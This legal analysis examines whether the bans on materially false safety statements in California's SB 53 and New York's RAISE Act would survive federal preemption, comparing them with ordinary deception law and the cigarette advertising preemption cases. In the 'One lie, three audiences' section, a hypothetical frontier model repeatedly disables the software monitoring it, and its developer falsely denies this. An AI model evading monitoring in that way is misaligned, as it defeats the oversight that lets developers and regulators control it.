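# The bans on false safety statements in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act under federal preemption exceptions

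## What the two laws forbid and how preemption exceptions work

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. Both require these companies to publish information about how they handle the risk of a catastrophe, and both forbid them to make materially false or misleading statements on the subject. Whether these false-statement bans last depends partly on whether Congress overrides them, which lawyers call preemption. Federal proposals to preempt state AI laws usually include exceptions, also called savings clauses, which tend to spare state law that is "generally applicable". Congress had not enacted any such proposal by 3 December 2026, so the question for now is how a given proposal's wording would treat the bans if it became law.

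### The two laws and the companies they cover

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53, and then asked a group of experts for advice on the largest AI models. The group recommended transparency and pointed to the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 turned that advice into disclosure duties, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. This made California the first state with a statute specifically targeting the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

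New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on 19 December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she attached a memorandum complaining that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026 and that its purpose was to bring New York into line with California. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate as *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed article 44-B of the General Business Law, which the December act had created, and replaced it with a new article that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Summaries of RAISE from 2025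 therefore describe a ban that New York has since replaced.

The two laws share their main definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing power. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Companies that only use, host or build on another firm's model fall outside both categories, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in its New York briefing.

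"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Both laws exclude harm from information the public could already find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute.

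The remaining defined term is the frontier AI framework, a company's documented protocols for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must write one, publish it, review it every year and comply with it. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. Neither law sets the thresholds, so each company chooses its own.

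### The wording of the ban

California's ban, in subdivision (e) of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, has two parts. The first prohibits a frontier developer of any size from making statements that are "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or about how it manages that risk. The second applies only to large frontier developers and prohibits such statements about a company's "implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Neither part covers a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances".

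New York's ban is subdivision 4 of section 1421, in the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026). Like California's ban, it has one part for all frontier developers and another for large ones, with the same exemption. The operative words do not differ in substance, though California's exemption begins "does not apply" and New York's begins "shall not apply".

The laws' surrounding provisions differ in ways that could matter in practice. A California framework must describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten topics, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. A more detailed framework contains more commitments that a company can misreport. New York's article also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges.

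If a developer announces that its new model gives no useful help to someone building a biological weapon, but its own tests found expert-level help, the statement falls under the ban on false claims about risk, whatever the company's revenue. If a company with $2 billion in revenue reports that outside evaluators reviewed a model as its framework requires, but no such review took place, the statement falls under the ban on false claims about following the framework. A false claim that a chatbot keeps conversations private falls under neither ban, however many people relied on it.

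Neither part of the ban mentions a medium or an audience, so on a plain reading a blog post, an interview or a letter to a legislator can violate it as easily as a formal safety report can, even if nobody bought anything. Neither part requires proof that the company knew its statement was false. The developer's state of mind matters under the exemption, which requires a statement to be both made in good faith and reasonable, so an honest belief that no careful company would have held is not enough. Neither legislature defined "materially" or said who must prove good faith. Courts will have to settle both points, probably by borrowing from older law on deceptive business practices.

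If "catastrophic risk" covers only risks that are foreseeable and material, a developer accused of falsely denying such a risk can answer that it was too remote to meet the definition, so the denial was true. The attorney general would then have to prove the risk itself, which could mean litigating contested science. Statements about how a developer manages risk are easier to test. For example, whether a company ran the evaluation it described is an ordinary question of fact.

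### Who enforces the bans, and against whom

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* imposes a civil penalty on "a large frontier developer" that makes a statement in breach of subdivision (e). The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A frontier developer with $500 million in revenue or less is bound by the ban on false statements about risk but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for breaking it.

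The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk still matters for smaller firms, because a small developer that makes one violates the act. A separate chapter of SB 53, reproduced in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, protects employees who report violations. No frontier developer may retaliate against an employee responsible for handling critical safety incidents who has reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred and reports it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Employees can sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees.

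New York has the same gap. Section 1427, as it appears in the New York State Assembly's companion to the amending bill, allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, again only from large frontier developers. The article creates no right for private parties to sue. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may write rules to implement it, whereas California gave no agency the power to write rules.

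Both penalties resulted from bargaining. Late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature first passed allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for a repeat violation.

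A large frontier developer that departs from its framework can pay a penalty for the departure alone, and misdescribing what it did is a further violation. Both laws apply in addition to other law, so one false claim can break both the ban and a general deception law. New York states this rule in a separate section, the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). Both laws are also severable, meaning that a court can strike down one part and leave the rest in force. Severability matters more for preemption, because a federal law could displace the duty to publish a framework and still leave the ban on lying, or displace both.

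### Preemption and its exceptions

The United States Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a federal law can preempt a state law, meaning all or part of the state law stops having effect. There are several kinds of preemption.

Express preemption occurs when Congress includes a clause stating which state laws it displaces. Courts can find implied preemption even without such a clause, either because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate in a field, or because a state law conflicts with a federal one. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

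Conflict preemption seems to pose a modest threat to the false-statement ban, since a federal law is unlikely to require developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A conflict of purposes is more plausible. It could arise if Congress gave a federal agency sole charge of what developers disclose and a state then sued over the same disclosures. Both states let an agency accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of state incident reporting, but that option does not extend to the ban.

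Federal laws also differ in how much state law they displace. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in place. Other clauses displace state law on a subject whether it is weaker or stronger than the federal law, and exceptions matter most under these clauses.

Under Section 5 of SB 53, the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal government entity. New York's new article has neither provision. The difference is small, since federal law would prevail in any case, but California's "to the extent" fits a partial override, in which federal law displaces only some of the duties.

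When a federal statute has both a preemption clause and an exception, courts first decide whether the clause covers the state law. If it does, they decide whether the exception exempts the law. A challenger must win on both questions to defeat the state law under the clause. Even a law that falls within an exception may still be preempted, because the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case about airbags, that a savings clause did not bar ordinary conflict preemption.

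SB 53 has its own preemption clause, which illustrates step one. It overrides city and county laws adopted in 2025 or later that are "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" in their management of catastrophic risk. If San Francisco copied the false-statement ban into its municipal code, the clause would almost certainly override the copy. A city ordinance against false advertising by any business would survive, even though the city could use it to punish the same lie in an advertisement. Many federal drafters want to limit state laws in a similar way.

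Suppose a federal clause barred states from enforcing any law regulating the development of frontier AI models, except a generally applicable law. At step one, California could argue that its ban regulates what a company tells the public, not how it develops its models. A developer would reply that the part of the ban covering frameworks regulates statements about safety protocols for that very development. California's argument would be weaker if the clause said "relating to" instead of "regulating", because a law on statements about development fairly clearly relates to development. At step two, which concerns the exception, California would stress that the ban imposes a duty not to deceive, and the developer would stress that only companies past a threshold of computing power owe that duty.

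The laws' purpose could also matter, because some federal proposals explicitly exempt consumer-protection law. The evidence that these two laws serve that purpose is mixed. Both legislatures wrote "protect consumers" into their findings, and New York placed its article in the General Business Law, which also contains the state's main ban on deceptive practices. But most of the findings concern public safety and what government needs to know about frontier models, and a mass-casualty cyberattack would harm people who were not customers.

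Objections to singling out one industry came before any federal text on the ban. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that SB 53 rewrote the state's whistleblower law "for just one industry" when general law already covered the subject. They were objecting to the whistleblower chapter, but the same complaint applies to the ban on false safety statements. A preemption exception for generally applicable law could turn that policy objection into a legal one.

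Every state banned lying in business long before anyone trained a frontier model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act repeat that ban for only a handful of companies and only for statements about safety. If Congress preempts state AI laws but exempts generally applicable laws, or laws against deception, a court will have to decide whether to treat the two bans like the older laws they resemble or as part of the AI statutes that contain them.

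## How the bans compare with ordinary deception law

Common-law fraud, which judges developed case by case, lets people who lost money by trusting a lie sue the liar. In the twentieth century, legislatures added statutes that let the government act before anyone has lost money. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits deceptive practices nationwide. California has an Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and a False Advertising Law, and New York has sections 349 and 350 of its General Business Law. With few exceptions, these laws cover businesses of every kind.

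The false-statement bans have two parts, or limbs, that compare differently with this older law. The risk limb covers statements about catastrophic risk, and the framework limb covers statements about a company's own framework.

### The elements of deception

In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court explained that the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits misleading advertising and any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice." The False Advertising Law covers a seller's untrue or misleading public statements about its goods or services, if the seller knew the truth or should have known it with reasonable care. To prove deception under either statute, a prosecutor only has to show that a statement is likely to deceive members of the public. Even a literally true statement can break the law if it misleads.

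New York's section 349 prohibits deceptive acts "in the conduct of any business, trade or commerce", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349*, and section 350 prohibits false advertising. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that would affect their choices. Fraud is the hardest of these claims to prove. The plaintiff must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, that the defendant intended the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff did so and suffered a loss as a result.

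| Element | False-statement bans | California's UCL and False Advertising Law | New York's sections 349 and 350 | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Common-law fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Frontier developers (risk limb); large frontier developers (framework limb) | Any business | Anyone doing business or providing a service in the state | Most for-profit businesses, with exceptions such as banks | Anyone |
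| Which statements count | False or misleading ones about catastrophic risk, its management or the framework | UCL: any misleading business practice. False Advertising Law: claims about goods or services for sale | 349: any deceptive business practice. 350: advertising | Any deceptive claim, omission or practice | False statements of fact and some concealment |
| Audience | No limit | The public | Consumers at large | Consumers, including business customers | The person who relies on the statement |
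| Materiality | "Materially", with no definition | Importance to a reasonable consumer | Importance to a reasonable consumer | Likely effect on a consumer's choice | Importance to a reasonable person's decision |
| State of mind | No proof of knowledge, but see defences | UCL: none. False Advertising Law: knew or should have known | None, though a knowing violation can increase private damages | None | Knowledge or recklessness, and intent that the victim rely |
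| Reliance or injury | Neither | Neither for public prosecutors; private plaintiffs must have lost money or property | Neither for the attorney general; private plaintiffs must show injury | Neither | Both |
| Defences | The statement was in good faith and reasonable | No general good-faith defence | 349: compliance with federal rules | No good-faith defence | Honest belief; unreasonable reliance |
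| Who may sue | The attorney general, for penalties from large frontier developers only | The attorney general, local prosecutors and some private plaintiffs | The attorney general; injured people, for deception only | The FTC | The person deceived |

The bans' state-of-mind requirement is closest to that of California's False Advertising Law. A developer that honestly but carelessly misstates its test results in an advertisement violates both the bans and that law, but does not commit fraud. A developer that took reasonable care and was still wrong does not violate the bans, whereas the UCL, section 349 and the FTC Act make no general allowance for honest mistakes. For statements that both kinds of law cover, the bans are more lenient than the law that already applies to every other company.

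Materiality is less straightforward because it depends on who the fact matters to. Under the older statutes, that person is a consumer deciding what to buy, but the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refer to a need to "alert policymakers and the public" to serious risks. A court that read "materially" in light of these findings would ask whether a falsehood could have affected an official's decision or the public's understanding of a danger. If the court used the consumer test, the ban would cover few statements that only officials hear.

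The bans cover far fewer speakers than the older laws. In *National Commission on Egg Nutrition v. FTC* (1977), a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to act against an egg industry association that had denied there was scientific evidence linking eggs to heart disease. An AI trade association that denied all evidence of catastrophic risk would break neither ban, because it trains no models. But the bans do cover anyone who trains a frontier model, including a laboratory that gives its models away and sells nothing, which the False Advertising Law does not clearly cover.

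New York's general deception law, section 349, also gives a company a complete defence if its conduct is subject to federal rules and complies with them. The RAISE Act's ban has no such defence. If a federal agency prescribed how developers must describe catastrophic risk, a developer that followed those rules would have a defence under section 349, but under RAISE it would have to argue that its statement was reasonable or that federal law preempted the ban.

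### New York's consumer-oriented requirement

The main prohibition in section 349 does not mention consumers, but New York courts have long limited it to "consumer-oriented" conduct. In the leading case, *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995), the state's highest court required plaintiffs to show conduct with a broader effect on consumers at large. A private dispute over a one-off contract does not qualify. The pension funds met the requirement because the bank had given them the same standard documents it gave any customer.

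In 2025 the legislature tried to free the attorney general from this limit. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, extended section 349 to unfair and abusive practices and took effect on 17 February 2026, according to *New York Broadens Attorney General Authority and Embraces Enforcement-Driven Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Venable. The act also allowed the attorney general to sue over a prohibited practice whether or not it was consumer-oriented. Its statement of purpose called the courts' limits "atextual exceptions", meaning exceptions with no basis in the statute's wording.

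Hochul had agreed with the legislature to undo that part. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S8811* (2026), which repealed both the new paragraph and the statement of purpose. *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Hinshaw, lists the other changes. Private plaintiffs can sue only over deception, and the attorney general must normally give a company ten calendar days' notice before suing, up from five business days. The attorney general keeps the new power to sue over unfair and abusive practices, but only where the conduct is consumer-oriented.

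The version of section 349 that Hochul first signed would have come close to the RAISE ban. The attorney general could have argued that a developer deceived a state office in the course of its business, even with no consumer involved. Hochul signed the RAISE and FAIR amendments on the same day, so New York restored the consumer limit in its general law just as it enacted a ban without that limit for frontier developers alone. A company arguing that the ban is AI regulation would emphasize this. The state could answer that the limit belongs to one statute, and that fraud law has always protected deceived people who were not customers.

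### Nike's statements about its factories

General deception law can also cover what a company tells the public about its own conduct. Starting in 1996, the press accused the factories that made Nike's shoes in China, Vietnam and Indonesia of underpaying workers, abusing them and exposing them to toxic chemicals. Nike replied in press releases, letters to newspapers, and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors, saying that the factories obeyed local wage and safety laws and paid, on average, double the local minimum wage. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements to publicise a report it had commissioned, in which the former ambassador Andrew Young found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the UCL and the False Advertising Law, alleging that Nike's statements were false.

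Two lower courts dismissed the case because they found that Nike was taking part in a public debate. The First Amendment strongly protects such debate but does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, so the case depended on which kind of speech this was. The California Supreme Court held, four to three, that it was commercial. The majority considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content. Nike sold shoes. Its audience included buyers, since university athletic departments bought its shoes in large numbers and one of its letters to an editor had urged shoppers to remember its record on factory conditions. The content consisted of factual claims about Nike's own operations.

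The majority reasoned that commercial speakers can easily check facts about their own businesses, and that their desire for profit makes them unlikely to stop talking just because the law penalises falsehood. Nike's opinions on globalisation, or on what standards companies should follow abroad, kept full protection. The court did not decide whether any of Nike's statements was false, since the case had not reached trial.

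Justice Ming Chin objected in dissent that Nike's critics could make honest mistakes freely while Nike faced strict liability for the same mistakes in the same debate. The California Attorney General had filed a brief supporting Kasky and told the court that its ruling could affect future enforcement against corporate "image" advertising. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision (Proskauer law firm summary, *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*, 2003) but dismissed the case in June 2003 without deciding it, and the parties settled. The California ruling still binds that state's lower courts but not courts in New York.

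Most of this reasoning would apply to an AI developer. A company that sells access to a model is a commercial speaker. Its customers read its safety claims, and so do journalists, whom the court counted as part of a commercial audience when they are likely to repeat a message to buyers. A claim that outside experts tested a model before release is a factual claim about the company's own operations, which the company can check. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not customers. Nike's labour practices also affected factory workers rather than its customers, but the court reasoned that labour practices matter to a significant part of the buying public. California would have to show that catastrophic risk matters to people who buy AI services, which would probably be easiest with business and government customers.

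The argument that speakers can easily check their facts is weaker for claims about the size of a risk, because a developer knows which tests it ran but may not know whether its model could materially contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack. An executive who says that fears of AI catastrophe are overblown is offering the sort of general opinion that *Kasky* left fully protected. Later courts have also limited the decision to its facts. In *Weather Group v. McDonald's USA* (2025), a California appeals court distinguished it by noting that McDonald's had not made a statement about labour practices, according to Syfert's citation index entry for *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.*

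### One lie, three audiences

Suppose a large frontier developer uses a new model internally, and in tests the model repeatedly disables the software that monitors it. The company's staff conclude that the model could escape control with catastrophic results. The company nevertheless says its tests found no sign that the model can evade monitoring. It says this in the model's public report, in a confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, and in testimony to a state legislative committee. The risk limb covers the statement each time, since neither ban is limited to statements made to particular audiences.

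General deception law probably covers the public report as well. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and customers deciding whether to let the model operate their systems would want to know that it disables monitoring. In New York, a report on a public website looks consumer-oriented because the company gives every customer the same document. The FTC could bring a similar case.

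The company's best reply would be that it published the report because the law required it, not to promote sales. The purpose of promoting sales is part of the California Supreme Court's definition of commercial speech. The company could add that the court treated commercial and noncommercial speech as inseparable when a law forces a speaker to combine them. No law had forced Nike to combine its factory claims with its views on globalisation, whereas SB 53 does prescribe what a transparency report must contain. But the state requires only a summary of the assessments and their results, and the company itself chooses to include a false statement. The legislature also found that the major developers had published their safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, which suggests that they saw some advantage in doing so. A court would probably allow the claim under ordinary deception law to proceed,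 but the ban would spare the attorney general this argument about commercial purpose.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The False Advertising Law does not apply to a false statement in a summary, because the company said nothing to the public. The statement is also unlikely to mislead the public under the Unfair Competition Law or a consumer under the FTC Act, because neither would see it. Fraud would require the state to prove that it relied on the summary and suffered a loss, which would be very difficult if the office read the summary and did nothing.

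Only the ban clearly covers this lie. An earlier version of SB 53 required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, but late amendments replaced that duty with confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. If the assessments had remained public, customers would have read them and general deception law might have applied. Even with the ban, attorneys general may struggle to discover such a lie. New York's version of the duty, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), directs the state office to consider passing summaries to the attorney general. SB 53's clause on sharing reports mentions incident reports and employee reports but not these summaries, so a California case might depend on an employee coming forward.

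*Kasky* is the state's most helpful precedent on general deception law, but it offers little help with the testimony. The court wrote that an advertisement aimed mainly at consumers stays commercial even if the company also hopes to influence lawmakers. Testimony is aimed mainly at lawmakers, and any customers who hear about it are a secondary audience. California law also gives statements in legislative proceedings a broad privilege against civil suits such as fraud. General deception law would probably not cover the testimony itself, though it could cover a quotation from it in the company's marketing.

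The wording of both bans covers the testimony. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original RAISE Act, introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would check such statements by requiring outside verifiers to compare their findings with what developers tell the public, the attorney general and "other governmental entities". But one senator's later bill is weak evidence of what the legislature meant in RAISE. The ban is also most open to constitutional challenge when the state uses it against testimony, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition government and courts are wary of punishing speech in political debate. A judge might avoid that problem by reading the ban narrowly, perhaps by excluding testimony or applying the good-faith exemption generously.

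### The risk limb and the framework limb

The risk limb prohibits false claims about danger, which deception law has long prohibited. A seller who knows that a product is dangerous and tells buyers it is safe commits fraud if they rely on the claim and suffer a loss as a result. The FTC acted against the egg association's similar denials about heart disease without needing a statute about eggs. The risk limb still requires a falsehood, but not a buyer, reliance or loss. The FTC Act already required neither reliance nor loss, so the real change is that the falsehood no longer has to concern a consumer.

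Fraud law generally excludes opinions and predictions, and many statements about catastrophic risk are one or the other. The part of the bans that covers catastrophic risk has no such exclusion in its text. Its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect many of the same statements, because an expert's careful forecast is reasonable and made in good faith even if it turns out wrong. A statement about how the company manages risk, such as a claim that two engineers must approve any access to model weights, is a statement of fact and fits ordinary fraud law better.

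To prove that a company lied about following its safety framework, the attorney general has to compare what the company did with a document that SB 53 or RAISE requires it to write and whose required form the statute sets. Departing from the framework is already a violation, so this part of the ban works partly as a reporting rule that forbids a company to conceal breaches of another duty in the same statute.

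Ordinary deception law has a close parallel to the ban on false statements about a developer's own safety framework. For more than twenty years, the FTC has treated a company that breaks its own privacy policy as deceiving its customers. California has required many commercial websites to post a privacy policy since 2004, so some of these companies broke policies that a state had required them to write. SB 53 also sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A state can therefore argue that the ban holds companies to their own words, much as the FTC does with privacy policies.

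The ban on false statements about following a framework might survive even if federal law displaced the duty to publish one. SB 53's definition of a framework does not mention any duty to write one, so a company that kept a framework voluntarily would still have one, and a lie about following it would still fit the ban's wording. However, Congress might well regard a rule about statements on AI safety protocols as part of the state's AI safety regime, whatever the definition says.

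### Where the legislatures placed the bans

Both legislatures put their bans in business codes, but that is weak evidence that the bans are consumer protection laws. California's UCL and False Advertising Law are in Division 7 of the Business and Professions Code, headed "General Business Regulations", while SB 53's rules for developers are in Division 8, headed "Special Business Regulations", along with rules for particular trades. A company could cite the headings to support its case, although courts give headings little weight. New York's General Business Law contains section 349, a deception law, but it also contains licensing rules for private investigators.

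The connections between statutes are better evidence. Another article of New York's General Business Law makes any violation of its own rules unlawful under sections 349 and 350, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. RAISE has no such provision, and its enforcement section (New York State Senate, *Violations*, 2026) rules out the private suits that section 349 allows over deception.

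California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which allows plaintiffs to sue over violations of other statutes. In *Kasky* the court noted that this works even where the other statute gives private people no right to sue, and a federal court in California repeated the rule in *Smart v. US LBM* (2025). Because SB 53 leaves existing remedies intact, a prosecutor might use the UCL against a smaller frontier developer that made a false statement about risk, even though SB 53 itself provides no penalty for that violation. A private plaintiff would also have to show lost money or property, a requirement voters added in 2004. Using the UCL would not turn the ban into a general law, and if federal law preempted the ban, a UCL claim that depended only on breaking it would fail too.

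### The best case on each side

The states' best argument is that ordinary deception law has always included narrow prohibitions as well as broad ones. In *Kasky* the court described a tradition of trade regulation that included laws against false "Made in U.S.A." labels, false claims that blind workers made a product, and false claims of American Indian workmanship. These are clearly deception laws, although each covers a single kind of claim. On this view the bans are also specific rules against lying. They do not dictate how a developer builds a model or what it concludes about risk, and for public claims they are more lenient toward honest companies than the UCL is. The states would argue that if Congress preserves ordinary deception law, it has little reason to preempt a narrower and milder version of it.

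A developer's best response is that the bans, unlike ordinary deception law, apply only to companies that have trained a model above a computing threshold. Any seller who puts a false "Made in U.S.A." label on a product breaks California's labelling law, whatever the product is. But a developer below the threshold can tell the same lie as one above it without breaking the ban, even though, according to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Ordinary consumer deception law also mostly does not cover false summaries to a state office or false testimony to a committee, so the ban creates an obligation for those statements that other businesses do not have under that law.

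The states have the stronger argument when a developer lies about risk in a public report that its customers read, but the developer has the stronger one on the confidential summaries, where the ban protects a state regulator's information and no consumer is involved. False claims about following a framework are an intermediate case, because they resemble broken privacy promises when the company makes them to customers and false regulatory filings when it makes them to the state. Each ban covers all of these statements in the same few lines, so a court that had to classify the whole provision one way would find support for either classification.

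## When deception law escaped preemption in cigarette and airline advertising

The Supreme Court decided in two lines of cases whether a federal law that displaced state regulation of an industry's advertising also displaced the state's ordinary law against deception. Most deception law survived in the cigarette cases, but almost none did in the airline cases. Neither federal statute had an exception for generally applicable law, so the cases do not settle what such an exception would mean for the false-statement bans. But the justices had to distinguish general rules from targeted ones, and the outcome often depended on a few words in the preemption clause.

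### Rose Cipollone's fraud claim

In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's advisory committee reported that smoking was a health hazard, Congress required a warning on every cigarette packet. It also barred states from requiring any "statement relating to smoking and health" in cigarette advertising. By 1969 federal agencies were preparing stricter rules, and the California Senate had voted to ban printed and broadcast cigarette advertisements. Congress responded with a broader clause that barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of cigarettes that carried the federal warning.

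Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three cigarette makers in 1983 over her lung cancer and died the next year. Her husband and then her son continued the case, and their claims under New Jersey law reached the Supreme Court in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, asked whether the legal duty behind each claim was a requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health.

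Under that test, the plaintiffs could not argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried more warnings. They also could not argue that the companies had neutralised the federal warning by making smoking look healthy, because a ban on playing down a hazard is the converse of a duty to warn about it. But they could sue over lies about material facts, because that claim rested on "the duty not to deceive", which Stevens considered too general to be based on smoking and health.

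Stevens gave two main reasons. Congress had expressly kept the Federal Trade Commission's power to punish deceptive cigarette advertising, which suggested that it did not want to shelter fraud. Congress had also feared a patchwork of conflicting state rules, but fraud law would not create one because it applies the same standard, falsity, everywhere. Stevens also let the plaintiffs sue over express warranties, the promises companies had made in their own advertising. He reasoned that if a company promised to pay a smoker's medical bills, the company, not the state, had created the obligation.

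The other five justices rejected this method. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for three of them, would have let every claim proceed. He saw no principled reason to call the duty to tell the truth general and the duty to warn of known dangers specific, since both apply to makers of all products. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed that the distinction was inconsistent but would have asked whether a duty, whatever its source, bound the company in this case because of smoking's effect on health. Under that test, the 1969 clause barred the fraud claim too. Stevens admitted that both criticisms had "some conceptual attraction" but replied that he was looking for a fair reading of what Congress wanted. The fraud claim survived by seven votes to two, although only four justices accepted the reason that later courts would cite.

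All nine justices agreed that the 1965 clause did not stop people from suing over lies, because it stopped states only from requiring statements. By the same reasoning, a federal AI law that only barred states from requiring safety disclosures would leave them free to punish false statements that developers chose to make.

### Maine's statute and "light" cigarettes

Stevens won a majority for his approach sixteen years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008). Smokers in Maine had bought Marlboro Lights and Cambridge Lights for more than 15 years. The brands' low tar figures came from a machine that took a two-second puff once a minute. Unlike the machine, people cover the filter's ventilation holes with their lips or fingers, puff more often and hold the smoke in longer. The smokers alleged that the companies knew this and that people who smoked light cigarettes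 inhaled as much tar and nicotine as other smokers. They sued under the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act, which forbids deceptive practices in any trade.

The Court ruled for the smokers, five to four. Stevens wrote that the words "based on smoking and health" describe the state's rule, not the particular case, and Maine's rule does not mention smoking or health. The plaintiffs had probably suffered harm to their health, and the word "light" appealed to buyers for health reasons, but Congress had preempted rules about smoking and health, not every lawsuit about harm from smoking. Stevens added in a footnote that neither Maine's legislature nor its attorney general had written special rules for cigarette advertising.

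The companies also argued that the FTC had encouraged low-tar cigarettes and that the lawsuit would obstruct its policy. The Court found no such policy. The FTC had never required companies to publish tar figures or approved the word "light", and it had acted against misleading uses of the machine results. The Court also rejected the companies' suggestion that Congress had left deceptive cigarette advertising to the FTC alone, partly because the small agency had long depended on the states for help.

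Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Scalia and Samuel Alito. Under Maine law a deceptive claim must be material, and he argued that "light" mattered to these buyers only because of what smoking does to health. He reasoned that a verdict for them would require the companies to describe the health effects of smoking in a particular way, and that juries in different states could require different descriptions. Under his reading, buyers could still sue over a false claim that a cigarette was American-made. He also quoted lower-court judges who had struggled with the *Cipollone* plurality's distinctions, including one in Georgia who called applying them to a complaint "an impossibility".

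### The Massachusetts advertising rules

Between those two decisions, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules on cigarette advertising in *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001). The state's attorney general had issued the rules in January 1999 under its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which is worded almost identically to Maine's. The rules applied even to advertisements that contained nothing false. They made it "an unfair or deceptive act or practice" to advertise cigarettes outdoors within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. In shops within the same distance, they prohibited cigarette advertising lower than five feet from the floor, at a child's eye level.

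Massachusetts argued that the rules were not based on smoking and health because they protected children from exposure to advertising, and that they governed the location of advertisements, not their content. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments. She reasoned that people worry about children seeing cigarette advertisements because smoking is dangerous, and that the federal clause covered every requirement or prohibition, whether about content or location. The state could still enforce "generally applicable zoning restrictions" that treated cigarettes "on equal terms with other products".

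Stevens, dissenting on this point with three colleagues, thought that deciding where signs may stand was ordinary zoning and that nothing in any of the *Cipollone* opinions supported preempting it. Thomas later argued in his *Altria* dissent that if preemption depends on the duty behind a rule, the Massachusetts rules should have survived, since they implemented the same general duty that Maine's statute imposed. Stevens answered that the prohibition at issue in *Reilly* was the targeted regulation, not the general statute that authorised it.

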